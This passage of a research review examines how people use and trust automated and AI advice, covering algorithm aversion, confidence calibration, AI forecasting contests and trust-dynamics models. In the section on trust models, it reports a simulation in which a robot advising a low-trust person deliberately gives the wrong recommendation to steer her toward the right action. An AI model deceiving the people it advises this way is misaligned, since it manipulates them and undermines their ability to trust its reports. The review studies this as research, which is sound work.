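Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, found no sign that people who are surer of themselves use a decision aid less. We would expect them to use it less if people chose between their own judgement and a machine's by comparing their confidence in each. Eighty students in Tel Aviv inspected pictures of products and decided which were faulty, first alone and then with an alarm system. The system was right 90% of the time for half of them and 70% of the time for the other half. Participants working alone were right about 81% of the time, if we convert the paper's measure of sensitivity into accuracy for someone who makes both kinds of error equally often.

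Confidence after working alone did not predict how closely people followed either system, but trust partly did. People who trusted the system more after a training session were more willing to pass a product when the system recommended passing it (a correlation of 0.31), but no more willing to reject one when the system raised an alarm.

By the same conversion, people with the better system reached about 84% without feedback, still well below the 90% they could have had by always obeying it. With feedback after each decision they reached about 89%. Their confidence rose as well, so the feedback did not work by making them feel less sure. (They were rating decisions made with the system's help, however, so their answers probably reflected confidence in the system too.)

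Overconfidence explains the results for the worse system less well. The students followed some of its advice and did slightly worse than they had done alone, even when they received feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the task as teamwork, in which both partners should contribute regardless of which is better. This could explain why the students gave too little weight to a good system and too much to a bad one.

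The study does not rule out a role for overconfidence. It measured confidence with a single question on a five-point scale. A confident, skilled person also has good reason to ignore a poor system. All participants had practised with feedback before rating their confidence, which may already have removed some overconfidence.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People may also reject a machine's advice because they judge machines more harshly than they judge people. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) called this algorithm aversion. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) summarizes their work as showing that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms clearly outperform human judgement. *Human aversion?* (2025) adds that people punish algorithms for errors they forgive in other people. Overconfidence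 is not needed to explain this. The literature review in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), a study of dishonesty, reports that people often reject an algorithm's advice even when they know it is more accurate and that ignoring it will cost them money.

Logg and colleagues (2019) described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people are more likely to follow the same advice if they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

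Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have tried to reconcile these findings. One of them, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. It concludes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't require attention to an individual's circumstances, as in forecasting a product's sales. Jackson Lu, a co-author, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer a human if either condition isn't met.

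The more recent meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), combines 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. It finds a mild average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = −0.21). The effect's size depends on the domain and on what researchers call the AI. The paper argues that consumers' resistance is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. The twenty-year average may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond to AI now.

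These results are only indirect evidence about overconfidence, because the studies usually compare an AI with another person. Someone can prefer an algorithm's forecast to a stranger's and still prefer her own to both. People also discount advice from other people, as the students in Yaniv's experiment did, so the participants in Sieck and Arkes's experiments may have neglected the equation for reasons that had little to do with its being an equation. Those experiments can't settle this because they included no human adviser for comparison.

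### Calibrating people's confidence before they use AI

Sieck and Arkes gave people a summary of their calibration and let them decide whether to look at an equation. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested whether better calibration also helps when everyone sees the machine's advice. Participants used eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI system that was right 75% of the time also gave them its answer.

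In the first study, of 94 people, those whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly tended to have higher rates of both under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and over-reliance (0.34). This makes sense, since someone too sure of a wrong answer may reject good advice, while someone not sure enough of a right answer may accept bad advice.

The second study compared three ways of calibrating people's confidence, without any AI advice. Asking people why they might be wrong improved calibration, but they found it mentally demanding. Showing them how well their confidence had matched their results on 20 practice cases also worked, and they didn't mind it. Inviting them to bet on their answers did not reliably improve calibration. Participants who did none of these exercises were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than the two improved groups did, which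 suggests that people don't reliably notice when they need help.

In the third study, 57 people received the practice feedback and 60 did not. Both groups then answered each question, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. The feedback improved calibration, reduced under-reliance and raised final accuracy above the AI's 75%, but had no reliable effect on over-reliance.

However, the benefit may not have come from better use of the AI. People who had received the feedback were already right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, and the advice did not reliably improve on that. They had practised on 20 cases with the correct answers, while the other group had seen only a few demonstrations, so they may have learned more about incomes. This could also explain the fall in under-reliance, which the study measured as the share of final decisions that were wrong when the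 AI was right. A person who gets more answers right on her own will score better on this measure even if she treats the advice as before. Final accuracy did not reliably improve in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, which are a stricter test.

The feedback did make people more likely, when they disagreed with the AI, to side with whichever of the two was more confident. This is sensible if both are well calibrated. But when the AI had high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, people who had received the feedback made more errors than people who had not.

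This happened even though the AI was well calibrated. The researchers chose ten cases where it had low confidence and was right in six, and ten where it had high confidence and was right in nine. Its confidence was therefore misleading in 7 of the 20 cases, because it was right with low confidence in six and wrong with high confidence in one.

### How people rate themselves after using AI

People can overestimate how well they perform with an AI system's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test, consulting ChatGPT at least once on each. They solved 13.0 on average but thought they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, and people in an earlier study who worked without AI averaged 9.5.

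Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* presents this research, but the second study does not support its title. In that study, Fernandes and colleagues split participants into groups with and without AI and offered a small bonus for accurate self-assessment.

On average, the 245 people with AI solved 13.3 problems and thought they had solved 17.1. The 207 without it solved 9.7 and thought they had solved 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by almost 4 problems.

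People were also poor at telling which of their answers were right. In the second study, those with AI rated their confidence at an average of 86 out of 100 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong. Without AI, the averages were also close, at 78 and 73.

Participants in the first study also estimated how they and ChatGPT would each have done alone. On average, they thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without help, about 2 more than people in the earlier study solved. They thought ChatGPT would have solved 17.7, about 4 more than it did, although a few impossible answers above 20 inflate this average. When asked how they had used ChatGPT, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by copying in the question and accepting the answer. People can therefore overrate themselves and still rely heavily on a machine if they overrate the machine even more.

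People do not always overrate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test after working with or without AI. Every group underestimated its score, by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 questions, and the differences between groups were not statistically reliable.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students underestimated themselves, expecting to get about 38% of a test right on their own when the actual average was 51%. Those in the control group also greatly overestimated AI, expecting it to add 25.5 points to their score when its actual effect was 3.9 points. Students in the group given AI, most of whom had used it in an earlier session, were just as pessimistic about their own scores but much more realistic about AI, expecting a gain of only 3.0 points.

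## Do people forecast better with machine advice?

Few experiments have tested whether people forecast better with a machine's advice, and the largest used models that are now obsolete. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters, and far cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

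### How machine forecasters compare with people

ForecastBench is a continuing test that scores AI systems against superforecasters. Software generates some of its questions from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The others, called market questions, come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Market questions are often about one-off events, so looking up past frequencies helps less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters', including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the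 forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

This doesn't prove that the two are equally good. The confidence intervals overlap substantially, and the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to compare them with today's systems across different questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has disputed the finding. Its *Not So Fast* reports that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though the company admits that the sample is small.

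On the market questions, ForecastBench showed both people and machines a market price from ten days before the forecast was due, as Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the data. On the benchmark's index, higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Repeating the market price would score about 71. Superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but three-quarters of the leaderboard entries do no better than copying the price. The institute's own baseline models typically score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Parity on these questions therefore means that the best people and the best machines improve on a market price by about the same amount, but we can't tell from it how either would do without one.

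The Metaculus Cup, a contest that the forecasting website Metaculus runs for both people and machines, is a looser comparison. Hundreds of entrants made forecasts over about four months, and those who stayed closest to the right answer for longest earned the most points. In September 2026 an AI system won for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The scoring rewards forecasting early and keeping every forecast up to date, which is easier for software than for people with jobs. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, as Hindustan Times notes. Some may also have had machine help, since human forecasters now use AI for research.

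CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) gives an example of the differences that separate entrants. Early in the contest, the runner-up, built by the start-up Mantic, gave the eventual winner of Colombia's presidential election about a 40% chance, when the consensus was roughly 30%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.36 and 0.49. Mantic's chief executive picked this example, and a single question is very weak evidence of skill, but such differences add up over many questions.

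Metaculus also runs a stricter test, in which ten professional forecasters compete with the ten bots (automated forecasters) that did best on other questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. It then combines each side's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions, and compares the two teams. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score for each season. Negative scores mean the professionals did better.

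| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Choosing the bots carefully also mattered, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

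Two teams can nearly tie on average and still differ widely on particular questions. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions in the spring contest, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The teams evidently made different mistakes, so a forecaster who could tell when to trust the bots would have beaten both. The results don't show whether anyone could have known in advance when to trust them.

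All of these contests use questions about what will happen, and the questions resolve fairly soon. Decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they did something, such as how cutting a police budget would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year ago, and that experts still thought them worse than top superforecasters in November 2026.

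### An early experiment with advice from language models

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether people forecast better after talking to a language model. They ran the experiment in November 2023, when models were much weaker than they are now. Two of them had earlier found that GPT-4 did not reliably beat random guessing in a forecasting tournament.

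The 991 participants, recruited online, answered six questions about the end of December. Each answer was a number, such as the closing value of an index of US transport shares or how many refugees and migrants would cross the Mediterranean to Europe that month. Each participant received one of three chatbots at random and had to use it at least once.

The first chatbot was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to forecast as superforecasters do, for example by starting from how often similar events have happened. The second was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore such base rates. The control group used an older, weaker model instructed not to make forecasts.

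The table shows how far people's answers were from the truth. The researchers divided the errors on each question by the standard deviation of the control group's errors so they could average across questions.

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the bitcoin question | Error of the group's median forecast without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
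| Superforecasting instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

People's forecasting errors were 24% smaller with the superforecasting assistant than in the control group, and 28% smaller with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically reliable. This is surprising, because when the researchers put the six questions directly to both assistants, the superforecasting one was closer to the truth on all of them. For example, it overestimated the number of arrivals by sea by 20%, and the overconfident one by 471%.

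One question explains much of this result. It asked for bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of how many calculations the network's computers perform each second. The right answer was enormous, but many people seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin in dollars and answered far too low. The median answer in the overconfident assistant's group was about 100,000 times higher, and so closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a statistically reliable difference. But the researchers decided to leave the question out after seeing the results, and they say the finding needs replication.

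Even without the bitcoin question, people did better with an assistant the researchers had designed to be bad. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may have made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that most people have little idea how many commercial flights operate in a day or how many AI papers appear in a month. If their own guess might be wrong by a factor of ten or more, even a number 50% too high is useful.

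The last column of the table supports this explanation. A few wild guesses can greatly increase a group's average error but hardly affect its median forecast. The overconfident assistant reduced the average error but made the median forecast worse, as we would expect if it prevented wild guesses but pulled everyone's answers in the same wrong direction. Its own answers were too high on all six questions. An organization that combines many people's forecasts could therefore lose accuracy by giving them all the same poor assistant, even if most of the wildest errors disappeared.

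Everyone in the experiment had an AI assistant, so we can't tell whether the assistants helped people forecast better than they would have alone. The researchers think it unlikely that the assistants were harmful overall, but acknowledge that their data don't rule it out. The control group's model was both weaker and unwilling to forecast, and we can't tell which mattered more. The experiment is best read as evidence that a forecast from a fairly capable model is more useful to laypeople than a chatbot that won't give one. Because people gave single numbers, without ranges or probabilities, we don't know whether the assistants made them more or less overconfident.

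### People who reason with the machine

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a more recent pilot study, compared people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley and put them in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI and fourteen had one of four language models. Each team discussed ten yes-or-no questions drawn at random from a pool of 30 from the prediction market Polymarket, and each member then entered their own forecast. Afterwards, Ming classified the people with AI into three styles of working with the model. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always saying 50% would score 25.

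| Forecaster | People | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| The two best models alone | – | 4.6 |
| Polymarket's price | – | 3.5 |

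Ming concludes that people who reason with a model can match or beat the market. On average, these nine people did slightly worse than the market, though the market's score is just at the edge of the confidence interval of 3.5 to 4.1. They did better than any model alone, which would be synergy if the result holds up.

There are strong reasons to doubt this result. The nine people could have come from as few as three teams, and teammates discussed the same questions, so their forecasts weren't independent. Ming does not say whether teams were randomly assigned to get AI, and nobody assigned people to a style of using it. Those who reasoned with the model scored much higher on measures of curiosity and intellectual humility, so they may have been better forecasters to begin with. In the group without AI, people with these traits forecast better.

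Another problem is that participants may have seen the market's price. The questions were live on a public website, and Ming does not say whether participants could look at it. Anyone who copied the price would have scored about 3.5. Curious people who explored a question thoroughly would have been the most likely to find the price, so the best group may have done well partly by using it. Ming plans a larger study that will control when people make their forecasts relative to the state of the market.

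Some of the figures are also questionable. The 95% confidence interval for people working alone runs only from 14.4 to 15.0, which implies that their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9. But in a set of ten questions, a single 90% forecast that turns out wrong adds 8 points to a person's score, so we would expect the scores to vary far more. Ming also excluded one participant for a Brier score of −0.005, but an average of squares can't be negative, so the score was calculated or recorded incorrectly.

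The comparison between teams with and without AI doesn't depend on sorting people by style. The average error of all 42 people with AI works out at 13.6, only a little lower than the 14.7 of people without it. Even the weakest model had an error of 7.1 on its own, so on average people would probably have done much better by copying whichever model they had, as with Sieck and Arkes's equation. Even the people whom Ming describes as adopting the model's answers can't simply have copied them, because their error was 10.4, about twice the models' average.

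People often combine a machine's advice with their own judgment. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people made forecasts about running a city. When they saw recommendations from two AI sources, they still gave about a third of the weight to their own first estimate. That may be too much or too little, depending on how much they knew that the AI didn't.

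People and machines can also contribute to a forecast without either advising the other. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes markets in which people and software traded contracts on whether 30 scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. These mixed markets generally forecast at least as well as software-only markets, except in marketing and education. Each field had only five findings, so the exceptions could easily be due to chance.

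### Adjusting forecasts at work

Companies were combining human and machine forecasts long before language models. A firm that sells hundreds of products usually has software that projects future sales from past ones, and its planners then adjust the projections. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies to test whether the adjustments helped (*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, 2009).

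*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, describes how this worked. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales met to review the software's forecasts alongside promotion plans, weather forecasts and other information, and agreed on a final number. Planners are supposed to change the software's forecast when they know about something exceptional, such as a coming promotion. But the food company changed 92% of its forecasts, and the pharmaceutical and household-goods companies changed over 60%. The fourth company, a retailer, changed 14% in one group of products and 8% in another.

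On average, adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

Suppose the software predicts sales of 100 and a planner raises this to 130. If the company sells 120, the error falls from 20 to 10. If it sells 110, she was right that sales would be higher but raised the forecast too far, and the error rises from 10 to 20. If it sells 90, she moved the forecast the wrong way, and the error rises from 10 to 40. An adjustment therefore helps only if it is in the right direction and less than twice as large as it should be.

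Large adjustments probably did better because planners had a specific reason for them. Someone who knows about a promotion has information that the software lacks, whereas someone who nudges a forecast by 3% may just be reacting to random variation in past sales. In experiments that Fildes and colleagues cite, people adjusted statistical forecasts even without extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in noise. Lim and O'Connor (1995) found that people kept adjusting even when a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Planners should therefore make fewer small adjustments, but they shouldn't enlarge the rest, because a large change without good information behind it would do more damage than a small one.

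The poor record of upward adjustments suggests that forecasters were too optimistic. At the three manufacturers, upward changes averaged 57.5% of the software's forecast and downward changes 21.7%. A few very large increases inflate the first average, while decreases can't exceed 100%, but the median upward change was also larger, at 20.2% compared with 13.8%. Fildes and colleagues built statistical models to remove this optimistic bias.

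Some apparent optimism may be deliberate. Running out of a product can cost a company more than overstocking it, so staff may prefer a high forecast. In an earlier study of a large multinational, 92% of forecasters thought that office politics influenced their forecasts. However, the forecasters in these four companies said that accuracy was one of their aims. Deliberately high forecasts can also be wasteful, because reordering systems assume that forecasts are unbiased and add their own safety margin.

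Newer research in retail shows why the most accurate forecast doesn't always lead to the best result. Chakravorti and colleagues describe a study by Fahse and colleagues of bakeries that used AI to predict the next day's sales. The AI made forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but the bakeries sold less, possibly because a bakery that makes only as much bread as it expects to sell will run out on many days. A measure of forecast error counts ten unsold loaves the same as ten disappointed customers, but a manager may have good reason to prefer the unsold loaves. If so, she would do better to tell the software how much each mistake costs, or to add a margin when ordering, than to raise the forecast itself, which makes it harder to learn from later errors.

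Chakravorti and colleagues also summarize a large field experiment by Revilla and colleagues on forecasting demand in shops. AI forecasts without human involvement were the most accurate when demand was very uncertain and the forecast covered a short period. People improved on them when demand was more stable and the forecast covered a longer period. Human judgement helps only if people know something that the software doesn't, and unpredictable sales give them more noise to mistake for a pattern, even though managers might feel most needed when sales are hard to predict.

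## How do people learn how far to trust an automated adviser?

People who use the same decision aid for months can learn from its record. A sales planner sees each month how close the software's forecast came and can adjust how much to rely on it. Most researchers have measured trust with one questionnaire at the end of an experiment, which can't show how that trust developed. Fewer have asked people to rate their trust repeatedly as they work.

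### How trust rises and falls

In 1992 Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant for 60 trials over three days, with two pumps and a heater that could each run automatically or by hand. According to the summary in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), trust rose slowly while the equipment worked and dropped sharply when a pump failed on trials 26 and 40.

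Two failures in 60 trials is not many, so Yang and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds when failures are more common. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then 40 pairs, each with one picture from the series and one new one. For each pair, participants chose the picture they remembered, saw which one a program recommended, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the program from 0 to 100. The program was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Failures still lowered trust more than successes raised it.

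The size of the change also depended on whether participants' own answers were right. Wrong advice lowered trust more when their final answer was wrong than when it was right, although the advice was equally bad in both cases. Right advice raised trust more when their first choice had been wrong. This second effect is partly sensible, since such advice shows that the program can succeed where they fail.

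*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found a similar pattern in prediction tasks. Trust and performance generally rose over time when people saw the correct answers. But after following advice that turned out worse than their own judgement, people trusted the AI less and did worse on the next task.

Trust can recover for reasons unrelated to reliability. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people rated their trust in a robot that helped with construction tasks. Average trust was 76.5 after the robot succeeded and 57.0 after it failed, which was lower than before they had worked with it. The robot then apologized and displayed a sad face. This gave people no evidence that it would do better next time, but average trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss.

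### The Beta model of trust

Guo and Yang (2020) turned these findings into a mathematical model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. They represent trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape, and we can think of them as running totals of good and bad experiences. The average of the distribution is the person's expected trust:

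Expected trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. The two amounts can differ from each other and from person to person. Suppose someone starts with α and β both at 2, each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 3 to β.

| | α | β | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After eight successes | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
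| After one failure | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| After 15 more successes | 25 | 5 | 0.83 |

One failure after eight successes cancels half the trust gained from them, and it takes 15 more successes to return trust to its earlier level. In the model, trust also settles down over time because each new experience matters less when there are already many. A failure after 80 successes instead of eight would lower expected trust only from 0.98 to 0.94.

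Trust can fall sharply after a failure even if people aren't biased. If the failure in the example had counted as only 1, expected trust would still have fallen by 6 points, to 0.77, while a ninth success would have raised it by just 1 point. Someone who already trusts a system expects it to succeed, so she learns more from a failure than from another success. To show that people overweight failures, researchers have to estimate how much weight people give to failures and to successes. Guo and Yang did this and found that most people gave failures more weight.

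This has a lasting effect. If a system is right on a share *r* of tasks, a success counts as *s* and a failure as *f*, expected trust eventually settles at

*r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

With equal weights this is *r*. But if failures count three times as much, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75, and trust in one that is right 70% of the time settles at 0.44. More experience won't bring trust up to the system's actual reliability, because new failures also count three times as much. This may not be distrust, however, since a rating of 0.75 on a scale from no trust to complete trust doesn't necessarily mean that the person thinks the system is right 75% of the time.

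Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones that looked for threats. They gave the model each person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth rating after that, and had it predict the rest. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. They did not compare the model with simply repeating each person's last known rating, which might also do well if trust changes slowly.

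The model fitted most people, but some people's trust swung widely throughout, and four people reported almost no trust whatever the drones did. The model also assumes that people learn the result of each task immediately and that a system's ability never changes. A running total that never discounts old results is a poor guide to software that its developer keeps replacing.

Knowing exactly how much a person trusts an adviser is not enough to predict what she will do with its advice. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021), a simulated robot advised a person whether to put on protective gear before entering a building. The researchers compared the assumption that a person with little trust ignores the advice with the assumption that she does the opposite. Under the second assumption, the robot that planned only for the mission's success sometimes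 deliberately gave the wrong recommendation, because this was the best way to get her to do the right thing.

### Stated and observed accuracy

People often hear how accurate a system is before they use it. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) examines how much this matters once they have seen the system at work. In the study, 1,994 people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some heard beforehand that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others heard nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same 40 cases and the same model predictions. Halfway through, participants learned their own score and that the model had been right in 80% of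 the cases so far.

Before this feedback, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched to its prediction more often than the others. Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched before the feedback, but only 1.4% afterwards. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct prediction made no reliable difference.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model was right in either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases. Among people who saw it get 55% right, those told it was 90% accurate no longer followed it reliably more than those told it was 60% accurate. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed in the first half. In the second half, everyone saw the same predictions. People who had seen a better record followed the model more, whatever accuracy they had been told.

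It makes sense to learn from a model's record, but 20 cases is a small sample. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13% of the time. The stated figures came from tests on 500 cases, so someone who abandoned a stated 90% for an observed 80% might be overreacting to bad luck. But a model can do worse on new cases than on its developers' test data, so even a short record can be a useful warning.

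Yin and colleagues also found signs that people compare the model's score with their own and trust the model more if it did better, unless it fell far short of its stated accuracy. This fits the third experiment by Sieck and Arkes, in which people looked at the equation more after learning how often they had been right.

Stated accuracy, observed accuracy and the Beta model all describe a single overall level of trust, so a person can't use them to decide which cases to doubt. In the worked example, expected trust after the failure is 0.67 for every answer the system might give next.

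### When a system shows its confidence in each answer

Many AI systems can show a confidence score with each answer, such as 60% or 95%. If the scores are informative, a person can follow the confident answers and question the rest. But this improves decisions only if the person has something better to rely on when the system is unsure. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve. People also had difficulty with the cases that were hard for the AI.

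People also don't always act on confidence scores. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) repeated the speed-dating task with confidence scores added. Participants who had a more confident model were more inclined to believe that its predictions were right, but they were not reliably more willing to follow them. Stated and observed accuracy had larger effects on whether people followed the model. In a question-answering task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) similarly found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers.

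An AI's confidence scores may also be wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. In their first experiment, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Participants did ten practice tasks without being told the right answers, then said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident.

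Of the 84 people whose AI was miscalibrated, only 23 (27%) identified the problem, fewer than the third we would expect from guessing among three options. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right, and that confidence affected how they used the advice in 30 further tasks. Compared with people who had the calibrated AI, those with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice more often, and those with the underconfident AI rejected correct advice more often. Advice raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points with the calibrated AI, 7.2 points with the overconfident AI and 6.5 points with the underconfident one.

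The second experiment gave another 126 people much more help. The researchers told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, showed them the right answer after each practice task, and gave them the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly. But people with the overconfident AI became too wary. They accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often. Their gain in accuracy was 8.0 points, not reliably different from 7.2.

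People who were told that the underconfident AI was right more often than its scores suggested rated their trust in its predictions lower than people in the first experiment had. They also did not follow it reliably more often, even though they had been given a reason to. They seem to have taken the news that its confidence was wrong as a sign that its answers were poor too.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues at the AAAI conference on AI in 2026, reported a larger effect of misleading confidence. In the study, 184 people each answered 20 logic puzzles. After each answer, they saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence (high, medium or low), and could then revise their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26% without help. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence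 was "well calibrated" and by 2 points when it was "miscalibrated".

The paper applies these labels to single answers. It counts a right answer with high confidence or a wrong answer with low confidence as calibrated, and the reverse as miscalibrated. But even a system that is perfectly calibrated overall will sometimes be wrong when it is 90% confident. The experiment therefore compared cases where the system's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right with cases where it was misleading. People who pay any attention to confidence are bound to do better in the first kind of case.

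The results show that people paid attention to the AI's confidence. Those who started with a wrong answer and then received correct advice usually ended up right if the AI's confidence was high, and usually stayed wrong if it was low. They had little chance of learning to do better, because the AI's confidence was helpful on eight puzzles and misleading on seven. The two sets also contained different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap between 20 points and 2.

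### Learning to correct a system's confidence

People can learn to correct for an adviser's misleading confidence if the errors are consistent and they see the outcomes. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched an animation of coloured dots and saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most, along with its confidence. They then judged whether the AI was right and learned immediately whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

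Li and Steyvers showed four groups advice from an AI that was right half the time, but varied the confidence scores that came with it. In the standard group, scores were usually above 50% when the AI was right and below 50% when it was wrong. Scores were too high in the overconfident group and too low in the underconfident group. In the reversed group, high confidence was a sign that the AI was wrong.

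| AI's confidence | Accuracy on trials 1–10 | Accuracy on trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People with an overconfident or underconfident AI ended up doing as well as those in the standard group. They had become better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious. People with the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end, they accepted only 19% of the wrong ones and 92% of the right ones.

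People found reversed confidence much harder to learn. In that group, 44% were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. These people had mostly stopped treating high confidence as a good sign, but had not learned to treat it as a bad one.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two parts, one more than the Beta model. Baseline trust is how far a person believes the AI regardless of its confidence, and sensitivity is how much their belief changes when the AI's confidence changes. After each trial, the person adjusts both in proportion to how much the result surprised them. In all groups, people began by treating a confidence of 50% as about a 65% chance that the AI was right. By the end, according to the fitted model, people with the overconfident AI treated the same score as about a 13% chance, and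 people with the underconfident AI treated it as about 92%. Sensitivity allows a person to trust one answer more than another, and it had to become negative in the reversed group.

### Why people learned in one experiment and not in the others

The most obvious difference between these experiments is whether people saw outcomes.

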